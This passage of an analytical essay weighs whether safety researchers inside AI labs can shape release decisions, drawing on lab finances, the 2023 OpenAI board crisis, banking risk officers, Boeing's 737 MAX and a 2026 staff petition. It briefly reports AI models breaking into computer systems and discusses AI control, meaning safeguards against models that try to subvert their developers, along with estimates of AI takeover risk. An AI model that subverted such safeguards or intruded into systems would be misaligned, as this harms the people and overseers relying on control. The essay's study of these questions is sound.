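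These conditions applied to the company's legal form and did not set dates for training or releasing a model. They are good evidence that funders can make a lab reorganise, but much weaker evidence that funders decide when it releases a model.

A contract can affect releases more directly if it gives a partner access to the lab's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the board it had set up with OpenAI to review such deployments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied it but later confirmed it. Even if a safety researcher at OpenAI had persuaded every executive there to wait, the model could still have reached the public.

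Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Broadcom and Google, are also its investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, a chip company, provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google sells Anthropic cloud computing, owns part of it, and competes with it through Google DeepMind. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares, which left $10 billion available. If a lab's financing depends on meeting targets for sales or new models, a delay could directly cost it that money.

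A supplier that also competes with a lab could use its position to punish the lab for moving slowly, but it has at least as much reason to punish it for moving fast. Dependence on a supplier therefore makes a lab vulnerable but does not necessarily push it to move faster.

### How fixed payments turn a delay into a cash problem

The need for more money can influence a lab's decisions even if its investors have no vote and no contract that gives them leverage. The lab's executives know they will have to go back to investors, so they may avoid anything that would make it harder to raise money again. The strength of this pressure depends on how soon the lab will need the money.

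Suppose a lab must pay $1 billion a week for computing power, even if it doesn't use all of it. Its existing products bring in $0.9 billion a week, and a new model would raise this to $1.2 billion. Ignoring other costs, the lab loses $0.1 billion a week until it releases the model and makes $0.2 billion a week afterwards. A ten-week delay would therefore cost it $3 billion, because it would lose $1 billion over that period instead of making $2 billion.

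With $0.5 billion in the bank, the lab would run out of cash after five weeks. It would then have to either release its new model early or ask investors for money while the model was still unavailable. With $50 billion, it would have $49 billion left after ten weeks. The delay would cost the same $3 billion, but nothing would force the lab to end it.

The problem comes from the fixed payments. If the lab could cancel a fifth of its computing power during the delay, it would pay $0.8 billion a week and its reserves would grow.

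Anthropic's obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that the company cannot cancel about 70% of its main computing contracts by value.

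Anthropic's customers are much less committed than the company is. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

The payments due in the first year average $1.36 billion a week. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $1.30 billion a week, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If revenue stopped growing, it would not quite cover these payments, let alone salaries.

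But Anthropic also has very large reserves. Tully put its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before the listing, and Zinner reported that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. Together that is $239 billion, although the first figure will have changed somewhat since. Six weeks without revenue would cost about $7.8 billion, or 3% of the total. A six-week delay in training should cost far less, since customers would keep paying for the existing models.

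Longer delays call for a longer calculation. The table below assumes that Anthropic raises no more money, has no costs except these commitments, and pays what it owes between October 2027 and the end of 2030 in equal instalments:

| Annual revenue until 2030 | Shortfall by end of 2030 | When $239 billion runs out |
|---|---|---|
| **Third-quarter rate ($67.8 billion)** | $163 billion | After 2030 |
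| **Half that rate** | $307 billion | Early 2030 |
| **None** | $452 billion | Early 2029 |

Salaries and other costs would bring these dates forward, and investors would get nervous well before the money ran out. Even so, the commitments would take years rather than weeks to exhaust Anthropic's reserves. The outcome also depends heavily on whether customers stay. A lab that stopped for a year might lose many of them to a rival with a better model, and would then have to make the same payments from a smaller income. Over a long delay, investor pressure on a rich lab would therefore come largely from race pressure.

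Executives can reduce the problem in other ways. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. During a pause in training, Anthropic could also use some of the idle chips to serve customers, if demand were high enough. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and only $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. It could also let temporary rentals lapse. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead.

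That expense helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The loss also included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

OpenAI is in a tighter financial position. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned. An adjusted loss differs from cash spending, but if OpenAI used up cash at that rate, a $50 billion reserve would last about 14 months. Executives who expect to need new money within a year or two have good reason to care what investors think of a delay.

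Yet OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed the launch of Astra in that same quarter. A lab with heavy losses was evidently able to wait a few weeks, but it is harder to say whether its investors would have tolerated a six-month delay.

Google DeepMind is the clearest exception to premise 2 because it hardly needs outside money. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and can cover the cost of releasing a model late. If Google DeepMind still releases models about as quickly as the other labs, the reason must be race pressure or its leaders' own preferences, and cannot be fear of running out of money.

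A stock exchange listing adds less pressure than one might think. Zinner noted that when Anthropic's share price falls, investors trading with one another lose money, but the company's bank balance stays the same. A low price hurts the company if it wants to sell more shares, or if employees paid partly in shares start to leave.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The strongest evidence for informal investor power comes from OpenAI, whose investors had no votes over its board. In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled the whole company, and Microsoft had no seat on it despite having committed about $13 billion.

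On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. Some investors also explored suing the board, according to Reuters, though none did. Microsoft had a different kind of leverage because, according to Semafor, it had so far delivered only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and much of it was computing power.

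None of this changed the directors' minds that weekend. Late on Sunday, they appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday, November 20, 2023, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days before the letter.

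Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer seat.

Investors lobbied the board, raised the prospect of lawsuits and, in Microsoft's case, offered to hire all the staff. The staff threatened to leave the board in charge of an almost empty company. The directors held out against the investors' lobbying for two days, then gave way less than two days after the staff's letter. This suggests that lobbying alone was not enough, but Microsoft's offer came only hours before the letter, so the timing doesn't show how much each one mattered. The two probably reinforced each other. Microsoft's offer gave employees jobs to go to if they left together, and their willingness to take those jobs made the board fear the offer.

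The employees also had a financial interest. Many stood to sell shares in the Thrive deal, so part of the investors' influence may have worked through the staff. (Staff petitions on other subjects, where employees have less money at stake, may be a better guide to what they can do alone.)

Even then, the board had the legal right to stand firm and let the staff leave. When executives warned that the board's actions could destroy the company, director Helen Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission, according to the *New York Times*. But if the staff had left, Microsoft would have had most of OpenAI's researchers, without a nonprofit board above them, and it is hard to see how that would have made AI safer.

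The crisis is an imperfect test of premise 2 because the dispute was over who should lead OpenAI, not whether to stop a training run or a launch. Stokel-Walker recounted that an independent review found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. Investors and staff might react less strongly to a month's delay than to losing a popular chief executive. Still, the episode is a reason to doubt that a lab's charter describes who holds power. OpenAI's foundation now has more explicit powers than those the nonprofit board used in 2023, but staff can still resign and suppliers can still hire them.

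### What going public does to research

Managers anticipate what investors want and adjust budgets, deadlines and hiring to match. Most investor pressure works this way and never reaches a boardroom. Studies of ordinary companies give some idea of how large these adjustments can be.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) examined about 1,800 American firms that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, some of which withdrew and stayed private. Weaker firms may be more likely to withdraw, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each firm filed. Firms are more likely to withdraw when the market falls, and a general fall has little to do with the quality of a particular firm's research. This let him compare firms that differed mainly in how the market moved after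 they filed.

Going public didn't noticeably change how many patents firms produced, but it reduced the patents' quality, measured by citations from later patents, by about 40% relative to firms that stayed private. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. Public firms partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying companies that held patents.

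The result suggests that a newly listed lab could lose some of its more exploratory research, including safety research with no clear product. However, most of the firms Bernstein studied were much smaller than Anthropic, and patent citations do not measure safety. The decline was also smaller at firms whose chief executive chaired the board, which fits the idea that more powerful managers feel less market pressure. Anthropic's founders hold the majority of general votes, and two of them are its chief executive and its chair, so the effect might be weaker there. Google DeepMind has belonged to a listed company since 2014, so a further change of this kind is less likely there.

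### Earnings targets and injuries at work

After a company goes public, financial analysts publish forecasts of its profits, and managers who miss them can expect the share price to fall. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied this pressure in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), which combined analysts' forecasts with injury records that individual American workplaces had reported to the federal safety regulator.

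Caskey and Ozel compared firms that met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group is the most likely to have strained to reach the target, and its rates of injury and illness were 5 to 15% higher. About one employee in 24 was hurt or fell ill in these firms, compared with one in 27 in the others.

The study is observational, so some other difference between the firms could be responsible. But firms that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the most injuries, as they should have if busy years were raising both profits and injuries. Caskey and Ozel also found signs of how the harm came about. Firms that only just reached their targets gave employees heavier workloads and cut more discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance.

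Testing an AI model, like maintaining a machine, adds to this quarter's expenses to prevent an accident that might never happen. A lab slightly short of its target might shorten a test or leave a safety post empty without anyone deciding to take a larger risk. A factory manager who cuts maintenance eventually learns from the number of injuries that the savings were a mistake, but a lab that tests less may find fewer faults and look safer.

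The comparison has limits. Factory injuries are frequent and mostly affect the firm's own workers, whereas the failures that safety researchers worry about most are rare and could harm millions of people. Anthropic had been listed for less than three weeks by early December 2026, so nobody can yet check how it behaves when it is about to narrowly miss a forecast. Its founders' votes protect them from dismissal, but a disappointing quarter could still lower the value of their shares and their employees' shares.

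The link between targets and injuries was weaker in firms that had a stronger union presence, did more business with the government, or faced larger increases in insurance premiums from injury claims. In those firms, someone could object to the savings, or the savings were less worthwhile. The pressure to meet a target therefore did not by itself determine how much care a firm took.

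## Which decisions the pressures leave open

Premise 3 is that competition and the need for capital settle a lab's training and release decisions. In the main reply to it, defenders of lab work can agree that no researcher will talk a lab into stopping for a year while its rivals carry on. But they deny that the same pressure decides whether the lab spends two more days on a test. Pressure works by making some choices set a lab back, so on their view it settles the choices that would set the lab back a lot and lets the people involved decide those that would set it back only a little.

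### The cost threshold

The reply is that a lab adopts a safety measure if someone competent proposes it and the lab can tolerate the resulting delay. When the delay is tolerable, the decision is marginal, and pressure does not settle it. A proposer is needed because someone has to know that the measure exists, get it working and explain it to whoever signs off.

Imagine a lab that has finished a model and can afford to release it seven days late. Its staff know of five measures:

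| Measure | Delay | Within slack? |
|---|---|---|
| Record every command the model runs inside the company | 0.5 days | Yes |
| Rerun a faulty safety test | 2 days | Yes |
| Let outside testers try the model | 5 days | Yes |
| Build a system that monitors the model's actions | 15 days | No |
| Investigate why the model behaved oddly in training | 60 days | No |

If different teams can work on these measures at once, the release is delayed only by as long as the slowest one takes. The lab adopts the first three and releases the model five days late. One researcher then finds a simpler way to build the monitor, which takes six days instead of 15. The lab adopts that too, and the release slips by one more day. Another researcher makes an excellent case for the 60-day investigation and may be right that it matters most, but the lab turns it down because of the delay.

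If one team has to do everything in turn, however, the first three measures take 7.5 days, so the lab must drop one of them. If it drops the half-day record of commands, it has exactly enough time for the rerun and the outside testers. The six-day monitor would leave no time for either of these, but would leave room for the record. The researcher's counterfactual influence would then be the value of the monitor and the record minus the value of the rerun and the outside testers. Anyone who defends lab work by listing the measures they got adopted should subtract the value of whatever those measures displaced.

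Extra computation can also delay a training run. If monitoring adds 20% to the computation a run needs, in line with OpenAI's estimate, a 30-day run takes 36 days in a lab with no spare chips. A researcher who reduced the extra computation to 5% would cut the delay from six days to a day and a half.

The rule probably overestimates how often labs will adopt staff proposals. Executives may choose not to use the slack they have, as OpenAI's seem to have done when they launched GPT-4o on schedule in May 2024. The rule makes more sense as an upper limit on what staff can get adopted than as a prediction of what they will get adopted.

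### Ten worried people at an unworried company

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025) uses this kind of reasoning in a pessimistic case. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their developers' safeguards. In the essay's scenario, a company is in a great rush and does little more than talk about misalignment, the risk that its AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended. Ten of its staff take that risk seriously.

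These ten have little political capital. Shlegeris argues that all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Whatever they introduce must therefore use few resources and be easy for colleagues to comply with, or the company will reverse it. They can still do complicated work if they keep the complications within their own team. They could gather evidence of danger, put some protections in place, and study how to make models more trustworthy. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were very thoughtful about it.

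Shlegeris concedes much of what the critics say about expensive measures. He describes a standard of caution that would make overall risk minimal if every developer followed it, and predicts that competition will probably keep developers from meeting it. He disagrees with the critics about what can still be done once a company has rejected that standard.

The essay also partly avoids the structural objection, because the ten staff change the conditions under which the company trains or releases a model, not when it does so. A critic could accept everything Shlegeris says and still hold that insiders have no say over timing. The question would then be how much of the danger depends on the timing and how much on the conditions.

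Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much computing power such a team could get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines it having 3% of the company's total. Ten people would be 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers, and one commenter argued that they could get more than a 1% share by picking projects with an obvious justification. Another, Rohin, whose experience was at Google, also started from 1% but estimated about 0.3%, because the team's work would be worth less to the company than other researchers' work. But Rohin also thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety work, so the exact figure may not matter much.

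They disagreed more sharply about who the ten would be. Several doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, and a defender of the scenario agreed that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. "Someone competent" is therefore a demanding condition, because a researcher who is excellent at finding faults in models may still be unable to get a busy engineering team to install a fix.

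Shlegeris usually advises safety staff to stay at a company that has very few of them, though this depends on their skills. One reader replied that people who had already left knew the company from the inside, so their departure was evidence about how much they could achieve there. Shlegeris had the impression that most had left because they found the place very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. If so, the company might still have adopted low-effort safety measures proposed by anyone willing to put up with working there.

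### How much of its lead a company will spend

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, grades the possibilities by how much political will there is to deal with the danger. Ryan Greenblatt developed many of the ideas in *Ten people on the inside* with Shlegeris, and the ten staff fit the fourth of these five plans:

| Plan | Who makes room for safety | What they have to spend |
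|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgments, but if they are roughly right, most of the risk depends on how much time and effort people are willing to give to safety. Greenblatt concludes that work should focus mainly on Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most.

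In the example above, a lab working under Plan D could adopt the six-day monitor but not the 60-day investigation. Under Plan C, even a two-month lead would be about long enough for the investigation. A leader who decided to use the lead could make room for more than a researcher could by shortening measures for years. This fits the common advice that leaders' views matter more than those of ordinary staff, and gives a researcher a reason to spend some time trying to change leaders' minds. Shorter measures are still useful under Plan C, since a lab can fit more of them into the same two months.

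### From 20% to 20.01%

Some defenders of lab jobs argue that a tiny influence can justify a career. They say that if the labs have even a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, a motivated person could raise it slightly, and that raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person.

The gain is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. If failure would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people, that gain would save 830,000 lives on average. Few careers save close to that many. The multiplication is correct, but the argument depends on how the 0.01 figure was obtained.

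Anyone who defends taking the job needs a reason beyond the 20% chance of success to think that a researcher can change the odds. The problem may have a one-in-five chance of being easy enough for any competent lab to solve, and a four-in-five chance of being too hard for all of them. The odds would then be 20% whoever took the job.

Suppose four labs are equally likely to build the system that matters, and a researcher joins one of them. The researcher has a one in ten chance of getting that lab to adopt a safety measure it would otherwise have missed. To reach the threshold rule's overall chance of one in 10,000, the measure would have to turn failure into success once in every 250 cases, because 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/250 = 1/10,000. It is not absurd to hope for that from a good safety measure. But if pressure left the lab no room for any extra measure, the one in ten chance would be zero, and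 so would the overall chance.

If the measure instead turned failure into success only once in 2,500 cases, the career would still be worth 83,000 lives. Almost any guess above zero gives an impressive total, whether it is a guess about benefit or harm, which is a reason to be suspicious of the method. A researcher who also sped up the lab enough to add 0.01 points to the risk would cancel the original gain, and nobody can measure effects this small.

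Critics have illustrated this point with their own example, in which a lab has a 20% chance of solving the problem and researchers at nonprofits would have an 80% chance if they had enough time. If the two chances are independent and either group's success is enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. Raising the lab's chance by 0.01 points adds only 0.002 points to that total, because four times in five the nonprofits would have succeeded anyway. Leaving the nonprofits less time cancels that gain if it lowers their chance by 0.0025 points, because the lab fails four times in five. A researcher at the lab therefore does net harm if their work lowers the nonprofits' chance by more than a quarter of the amount it raises the lab's.

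This example is somewhat slanted, since few people would give nonprofits an 80% chance. If both groups had a 20% chance, the researcher could lower the nonprofits' chance by as much as they raised the lab's before doing net harm. Defenders of lab jobs tend to think that useful safety work looks much like ordinary AI research and needs a lab's models, so they would put the nonprofits' chance below 20%. The main disagreement is over which group is more likely to succeed, and a 0.01-point difference will not settle it.

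The researcher's other options matter too. Someone who could add 0.01 points inside a lab and 0.02 points in government should work in government, even if the lab job would save many lives.

### Whether cheap measures are worth having

Critics can accept the threshold rule but argue that whatever falls below the threshold hardly matters. Suppose the five measures in the example, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, would reduce the risk of a disaster by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 8 percentage points. The three that the lab adopts would together remove 0.6 points out of a possible 10.1, while the investigation that it rejects would have removed 8.

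Rohin's version of this worry was more practical. He said that "approximately zero useful things" make nobody's work harder. Another commenter explained that software that barely works tends to break when someone changes it, so a change needs a benefit to offset that risk. Even asking colleagues for information takes their time. If every useful measure is a nuisance to somebody, and the company reverses anything that is a nuisance, the ten staff will achieve very little.

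But Rohin suggested that monitoring a company's internal use of its models after the fact could be an exception. This would inconvenience some people, though probably not prohibitively, especially if the company also learned something it wanted to know from the same analysis. Shlegeris thought Rohin was relying too much on the experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most.

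Researchers can also use these numbers to choose what to work on. Cutting the monitor from 15 days to six brings another 1.5 points within the lab's slack, more than twice as much as the three quick measures together. If one team must do everything in turn, the net gain is 1.1 points, because the monitor and the record of commands remove 1.6 points, while the rerun and the outside testers would have removed 0.5. A researcher who accepts the critics' view that the slow measures matter most therefore has a good reason to make them faster. This won't work for every measure. If staff need 60 days to investigate what went wrong, they may not understand it after six.

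### Whether a lab would adopt them anyway

Even without prompting from safety staff, a lab might adopt a measure that costs little and obviously helps. This is most likely when the measure also improves the product. For instance, a filter that catches attempts to misuse a chatbot reduces risk and spares the company embarrassment. The researcher who proposes such a measure may be highly replaceable.

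Safety jobs at the labs also attract far more applicants than openings. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* concludes that it is unclear how replaceable a successful applicant is, since the next-best hire may or may not be much worse. It still favors staffing the labs with people who care about the outcome over those mainly after status.

A safety researcher's influence probably differs between labs. Shlegeris said that the argument for staying at a lab did not apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more would add much less. This implies, somewhat awkwardly, that safety researchers have the most counterfactual influence over measures that require few resources at the labs where they would least like to work.

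Outsiders may deserve part of the credit as well. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, most promising lines of safety research began outside the frontier labs, which adopted them after they had shown promise. AI control is a recent example. In the monitor example, an outsider might work out how to build the monitor in six days, and an insider might then get it installed. Each could truthfully claim that the monitor would not have been installed without them, so adding up their claims would count it twice. Still, Shlegeris wants outsiders to produce research of this kind, which a few insiders could then put to use. A lab with no insiders might not use it.

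### Whether they make a risky release look acceptable

Critics also worry about safetywashing, in which a company promotes itself with safety work that does little to make its products safe. A measure that takes little time or money might reassure executives, regulators or customers about a model the company should have held back.

Suppose a release carries a 4% risk of disaster, and a cheap measure would reduce this to 3%. If the lab would release the model either way, the measure removes one percentage point of risk. If the executives would hold the model back at 4% but release it at 3%, the measure adds three points.

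The measure can tip the balance inside the lab only if the release decision was still open. A critic who believes that pressure had already settled the decision cannot also blame the measure for swaying the lab. The two objections are consistent only if the measure influences someone outside, such as a regulator who would otherwise have stepped in. Defenders face the same difficulty, because if staff can sometimes persuade executives to wait, they can also sometimes reassure executives into going ahead.

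Banks offer some evidence that this happens. Around the turn of the century, regulators introduced policies to control how much risk banks took, and many banks appointed chief risk officers. Banks' holdings of new, complex and untested financial derivatives then soared. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests that the risk officers encouraged this. They came to the job intending to get the best return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives looked good by that standard. The paper also draws on moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards.

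A safety researcher can partly guard against this by reporting the risk that remains as well as the risk removed. In the example, the researcher would tell the executives that the model still carries a 3% risk, and that 3% may be far too high. The researcher has less control over what the executives tell the public.

### Whether slack shrinks as the stakes rise

The threshold rule would not be very reassuring if labs started with plenty of slack but had none left by the time their models became dangerous. If slack in the example fell from seven days to three, the lab would drop the outside testers and the six-day monitor and keep only the record of commands and the rerun.

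Slack may shrink as the prize gets closer. Rivals may press harder, and faster research means that a lab gives up more progress for each day it waits. Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* described ways staff could lose influence even if slack stayed the same. A company might stop information from passing between its teams, or decide that people who worry about misalignment are too much trouble to hire. It might also use AI to do most of the work and tell only a small trusted group about its most advanced project. The company might then have several days to spare but nobody competent involved to suggest how to use them.

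Events in 2026 have so far pointed the other way. After their models broke into real computer systems, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted longer delays than any they had announced before. Clearer evidence of danger seems to have made a delay easier to defend, and with their main rivals also under scrutiny, delaying may have put them at less of a competitive disadvantage. However, both labs were doing well at the time, and neither believed that a rival was weeks away from a decisive victory.

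Staff can prepare for a tight schedule by doing the slow work early. If they design and test a monitor a year ahead, installing it might take two days, which fits even if the schedule has only three days of slack. Shlegeris urges researchers to work now on techniques that a small team could use later on a low budget. This is one of the better arguments for doing safety research before anyone knows which lab will need it, though early work helps only with dangers that people can foresee.

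### Risk officers at American banks

Banks also resemble AI labs in that their staff can earn a lot in the short run by taking risks that only occasionally turn into disasters. Banks are therefore a useful test of whether employees responsible for managing risk can reduce it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

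Each bank received a yearly score for the strength and independence of its risk management. Four of the score's six components concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that officer was an executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee met more often than average and whether any of its independent members had worked in finance.

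They then looked at "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis, roughly the gap between an average bank and a fairly strong one, had about 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the full period from 1995 to 2010, banks that scored higher by the same amount had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method. Banks lost 4.7% on average on their worst days, so even a 13.2% reduction would lower that only to about 4.1%.

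Strong controls did not appear to put banks at a disadvantage. Banks that scored higher on controls earned more on their assets the following year, and their shares did no worse in ordinary years and better in the crisis. If anything like this held for AI labs, they could exercise a good deal of caution without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

It is harder to show that the controls caused the difference, because a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this in several ways, such as comparing each bank with itself in other years and using changes at banks of similar size to predict a bank's own score. The link remained, but they thought that both explanations probably applied and were very difficult to separate. They also found that the banks hit hardest by the Russian crisis of 1998 strengthened their controls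 afterwards no more than other banks did. This suggests that banks have lasting habits that a single risk officer would find hard to change.

A later study found that chief risk officers did not reduce bank risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them. Risk committees did not reduce risk either, and the study found weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, but the new roles do not seem to have been the reason.

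The two studies measure different things. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer under their broad definition, so banks then differed in how senior and well paid the officer was and how active the committee was. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having the roles made a difference. A bank that fills a post only because the law requires it may give the person no power, or choose someone who isn't good enough to catch serious problems. The results are compatible if the effect depends on the officer's standing.

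These findings are mixed news for someone thinking of joining a lab. The banks that did better had given risk staff senior posts and had boards that paid attention. The chief risk officer was among the five best-paid people in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. A newly hired safety researcher seems more like a junior risk analyst than a chief risk officer, and neither study measured junior analysts' influence.

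### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Engineers on Boeing's 737 MAX raised concerns that should have cost Boeing little to address. In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. The following July American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Boeing gave up the idea of designing a new aircraft and put larger engines on the 737 instead.

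The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in 2020, found that Boeing staff had foreseen parts of the problem. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor would leave the system vulnerable. The investigators also described intense pressure to keep to the schedule and catch up with Airbus.

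The aircraft already carried two of these sensors, and Boeing's eventual fix was to make the software compare them. Under the threshold rule, this change should have passed easily, but Boeing had promised airlines that pilots would not need simulator training to switch to the new model, and had agreed to discount Southwest Airlines' planes by $1 million each if the training was needed. Minutes of a 2013 meeting recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more training and a harder certification. A change that took little engineering time could therefore look expensive to managers. For an AI lab, the equivalent might be a safety test that takes a day to run but could force the company to tell customers that a promised feature is unsafe.

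The 737 MAX crashes count against the idea that a low cost is enough to get a problem fixed, and against the idea that competition left Boeing no choice. After the second crash, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and the company survived. It could have afforded a much shorter delay to fix the software before the aircraft carried passengers. One disaster can't show how often engineers fail to get problems fixed, though, because a concern that leads to a quiet fix seldom reaches the newspapers.

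## When researchers change the pressures themselves

Premise 4 is that no individual researcher can change the pressures on a lab. Taken literally, this is plausible, because race pressure comes from several companies and at least two governments, and one employee seldom changes what any of them does. But researchers can act together. If a thousand of them can change the pressures, each contributes to the change, and a person deciding whether to take a lab job should count that contribution.

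Each researcher's contribution to a joint effort may be small. Suppose a petition with 1,000 signatures raises the chance of an international agreement by one percentage point. Split equally, each signature adds a 1 in 100,000 chance. The equal split is artificial, because removing any one name would probably make no difference, while the people who drafted the text and recruited the first signatories may have been indispensable. But signing takes only a few minutes, so even a tiny effect may justify it.

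Lab staff have tried to change the pressures through joint statements, public resignations and their choice of employer.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck.

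The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need more time, but that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

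This comes close to asserting premise 1, that rivals overtake a lab that slows down alone. The request is meant to avoid that outcome, since other labs would also slow down under a verified agreement.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause now (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, envisioned a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

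A copy of the list made on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous. The count later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that first evening:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 9.8% |
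| **OpenAI** | 350 | 3.3% |
| **Google, including DeepMind** | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Google's is far below the company's full workforce, so its share is especially rough. Meta had 62 signatories on the first day's list. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

Recruiters and salespeople signed the statement, but so did many of the people in charge. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist signed, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

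Executives' signatures probably made the petition harder for Washington to ignore, but they also make it weaker evidence that staff can influence their employers. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI, published the month before, had already pointed to the need for such tools, so the petition is very unlikely to have changed the company's position. Executives who ask the government to restrain every lab also give up nothing until the government agrees.

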